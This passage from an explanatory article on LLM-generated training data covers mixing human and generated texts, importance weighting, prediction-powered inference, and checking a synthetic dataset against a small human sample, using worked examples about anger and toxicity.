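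Correct proportions probably don't explain it either. In the example with three kinds of anger, 10% of human messages are icily polite, compared with about 37 of the 5,000 generated messages, or 0.7%. Replacing 125 generated messages with human ones would raise the count to about 48, or 1% of the dataset. The swap would add about a dozen icily polite messages written by people, some of them perhaps unlike anything the model produces. Mixing in human data can therefore restore missing kinds of text while barely correcting the proportions.

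Results for subjective categories are more mixed. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) started with a tenth of the human training data for each of ten tasks, then added either more human texts or texts generated by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Adding human texts generally worked better for offensive language, condescension and exaggeration. Adding generated texts worked better for a task with 13 emotions, some of them rare. But the researchers had balanced the generated texts across the emotions and left the human texts with their natural imbalance, so the advantage may come from having more examples of rare emotions rather than from using generated text.

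The benefit also depends on how much human data a team has. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, a survey by Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), reports that adding 100 generated texts to 100 real ones raised classification scores by 3 to 26 points, while gains with 1,000 real texts were under 5 points. The survey is inconsistent about which studies these figures come from, so they are only a rough guide.

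Mixing human and generated data doesn't always help. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on preference data, which teach a chatbot which of two answers is better. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and a generated one cost one or two cents. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, the average result of mixing never beat the better of the two pure sources. On summaries, for instance, one Llama model won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixed data, 59% after training on human data alone, and 72% after the best run on generated data alone. Another model judged the comparisons by which answer was more helpful or which summary was better, so a dataset can succeed by that standard without representing any human category.

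### Weighting the texts that exist

If a generated dataset contains the right kinds of text in the wrong proportions, researchers can give each text *x* the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is its frequency among human texts and *q* its frequency in the generated data. For any quantity *f*(*x*), such as a classifier's error on the text,

Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

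The generated frequencies cancel, leaving the average over human texts. The weights for the three kinds of anger, calculated from unrounded shares, are as follows.

| | Open accusation | Sarcasm | Icy politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated share | 84% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Human share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight | 0.7 | 1.9 | 14 |

About seven texts in a thousand now carry a tenth of the total weight, so if even two of them are unusual, they will skew the results. By a standard approximation, an average over the 1,000 weighted texts is only about as precise as an average over 420 texts in the right proportions. The weights are also uncertain. If a team finds 20 icily polite messages among 200 human ones, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 15%, which puts the weight between 8 and 20.

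The equation also requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero wherever *p*(*x*) is. If the model never writes a message, there is no copy to weight, so weighting can't recover it. This applies within the subtypes too. Seven icily polite emails to a landlord can be weighted to match the tenth of human anger that is icily polite, but they include no examples of icy politeness between sisters.

Real texts don't come sorted into three kinds with known shares, so researchers have to estimate the weights. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, do this with two classifiers, one trained on 200 to 400 human texts and the other on the generated data. The full weight for a text and its label *y* has two parts:

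*p*(*x*, *y*)/*q*(*x*, *y*) = [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · [*p*(*y* | *x*)/*q*(*y* | *x*)]

Kuo and colleagues estimate only the label part of the weight. They assume that a good prompt makes the generated texts resemble human ones, so that *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is close to 1. They report that training with their weights works better than ordinary training on several classification tasks. The method makes sense when the generated labels are doubtful. But if every label is correct, the label part is 1 for every text, and the dataset keeps its proportions of 84%, 15% and 0.7%.

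### Correcting a model's labels on human text

Researchers sometimes want a number, such as the share of posts on a platform that are toxic, and not a dataset. Prediction-powered inference estimates it by combining a model's labels on many human texts with people's labels on a few. Suppose a model labels 12% of 10,000 human posts as toxic. People then check 500 posts drawn at random. The model calls 13% of these toxic, while people call 18% toxic. The model's figure is therefore about 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is

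12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation and explains that the uncertainty from the checked sample depends on how much the model's labels differ from people's. If the model in the example missed 30 posts that people called toxic and wrongly flagged 5, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the human labels alone.

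The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is biased. With a poor model, the estimate could be less precise than one based on the human labels alone, but researchers can avoid this by scaling down the model's contribution, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. The choice of posts to check matters more. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that a related method works only if every text has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. A team that checked only the posts it found interesting would get the wrong correction.

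*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) mentions toxicity ratings among the uses of prediction-powered inference, and *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applies the method to antagonizing rhetoric, a similar category. People labelled 1,000 random tweets, and the researchers used these labels to correct a model's estimates. The researchers also made a separate correction for each political camp, using only that camp's tweets.

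This method cannot fix problems in text that a model wrote, because it corrects only the difference between two labels for the same human post. If people checked 500 generated posts instead, they would learn how many generated posts are toxic, not how many posts on the platform are. If the generated labels were all correct, the correction would be zero, even if the posts covered only a narrow range of toxicity.

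Generated texts can make an estimate about human text more precise, under strict conditions. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) notes that any valid method has to assume or learn how the generated data relate to the real data. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, learn this relation by having a model write each new text from one particular human text. If the results for the paired texts are correlated, the generated texts provide information about the human texts. If not, the method ignores the generated texts, at least in large samples. The human-labelled texts alone determine what the method estimates, and the generated texts only reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Simply pooling the two kinds of text does not guarantee this.

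### Checks on a small human sample

A few hundred human texts are enough to check a generated dataset for serious distortion before use. They should come from the setting where the classifier will be used. The builder should reserve them for this check, because texts also used as seeds or to fit weights will make the dataset look better than it is.

The builder can check the spread within a category by embedding equal numbers of human and generated texts on the same topics and comparing the average distance between two texts with the same label in each set. If people have sorted the texts into kinds, the builder can also use the ratio *R*, which is about 1.6 for the three kinds of anger. Splitting the human sample at random and comparing the halves shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

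The distance between categories needs its own measure, because the separation ratio alone can't show whether two categories have moved apart or only become narrower. These problems need different fixes. More varied seeds may widen a category that has narrowed, whereas categories that have moved apart may need texts from near the boundary.

The builder can check whether the distortion affects a classifier by calculating recall separately for the most and least typical human texts. People who don't know the classifier's answers rate how good an example of its category each text is. If the builder splits 200 angry messages into three equal groups by typicality, a recall of 60% in the least typical group has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish it from a recall of 95% in the most typical group, but not from 70%.

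Finally, the builder can have a second model write the dataset from the same instructions and repeat the analysis. If a classifier trained on one version does badly on the other, or an emotion's position shifts, the result depends on which model wrote the texts. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models may share a habit, such as expressing fear through racing hearts, and only the human sample can show what they leave out.
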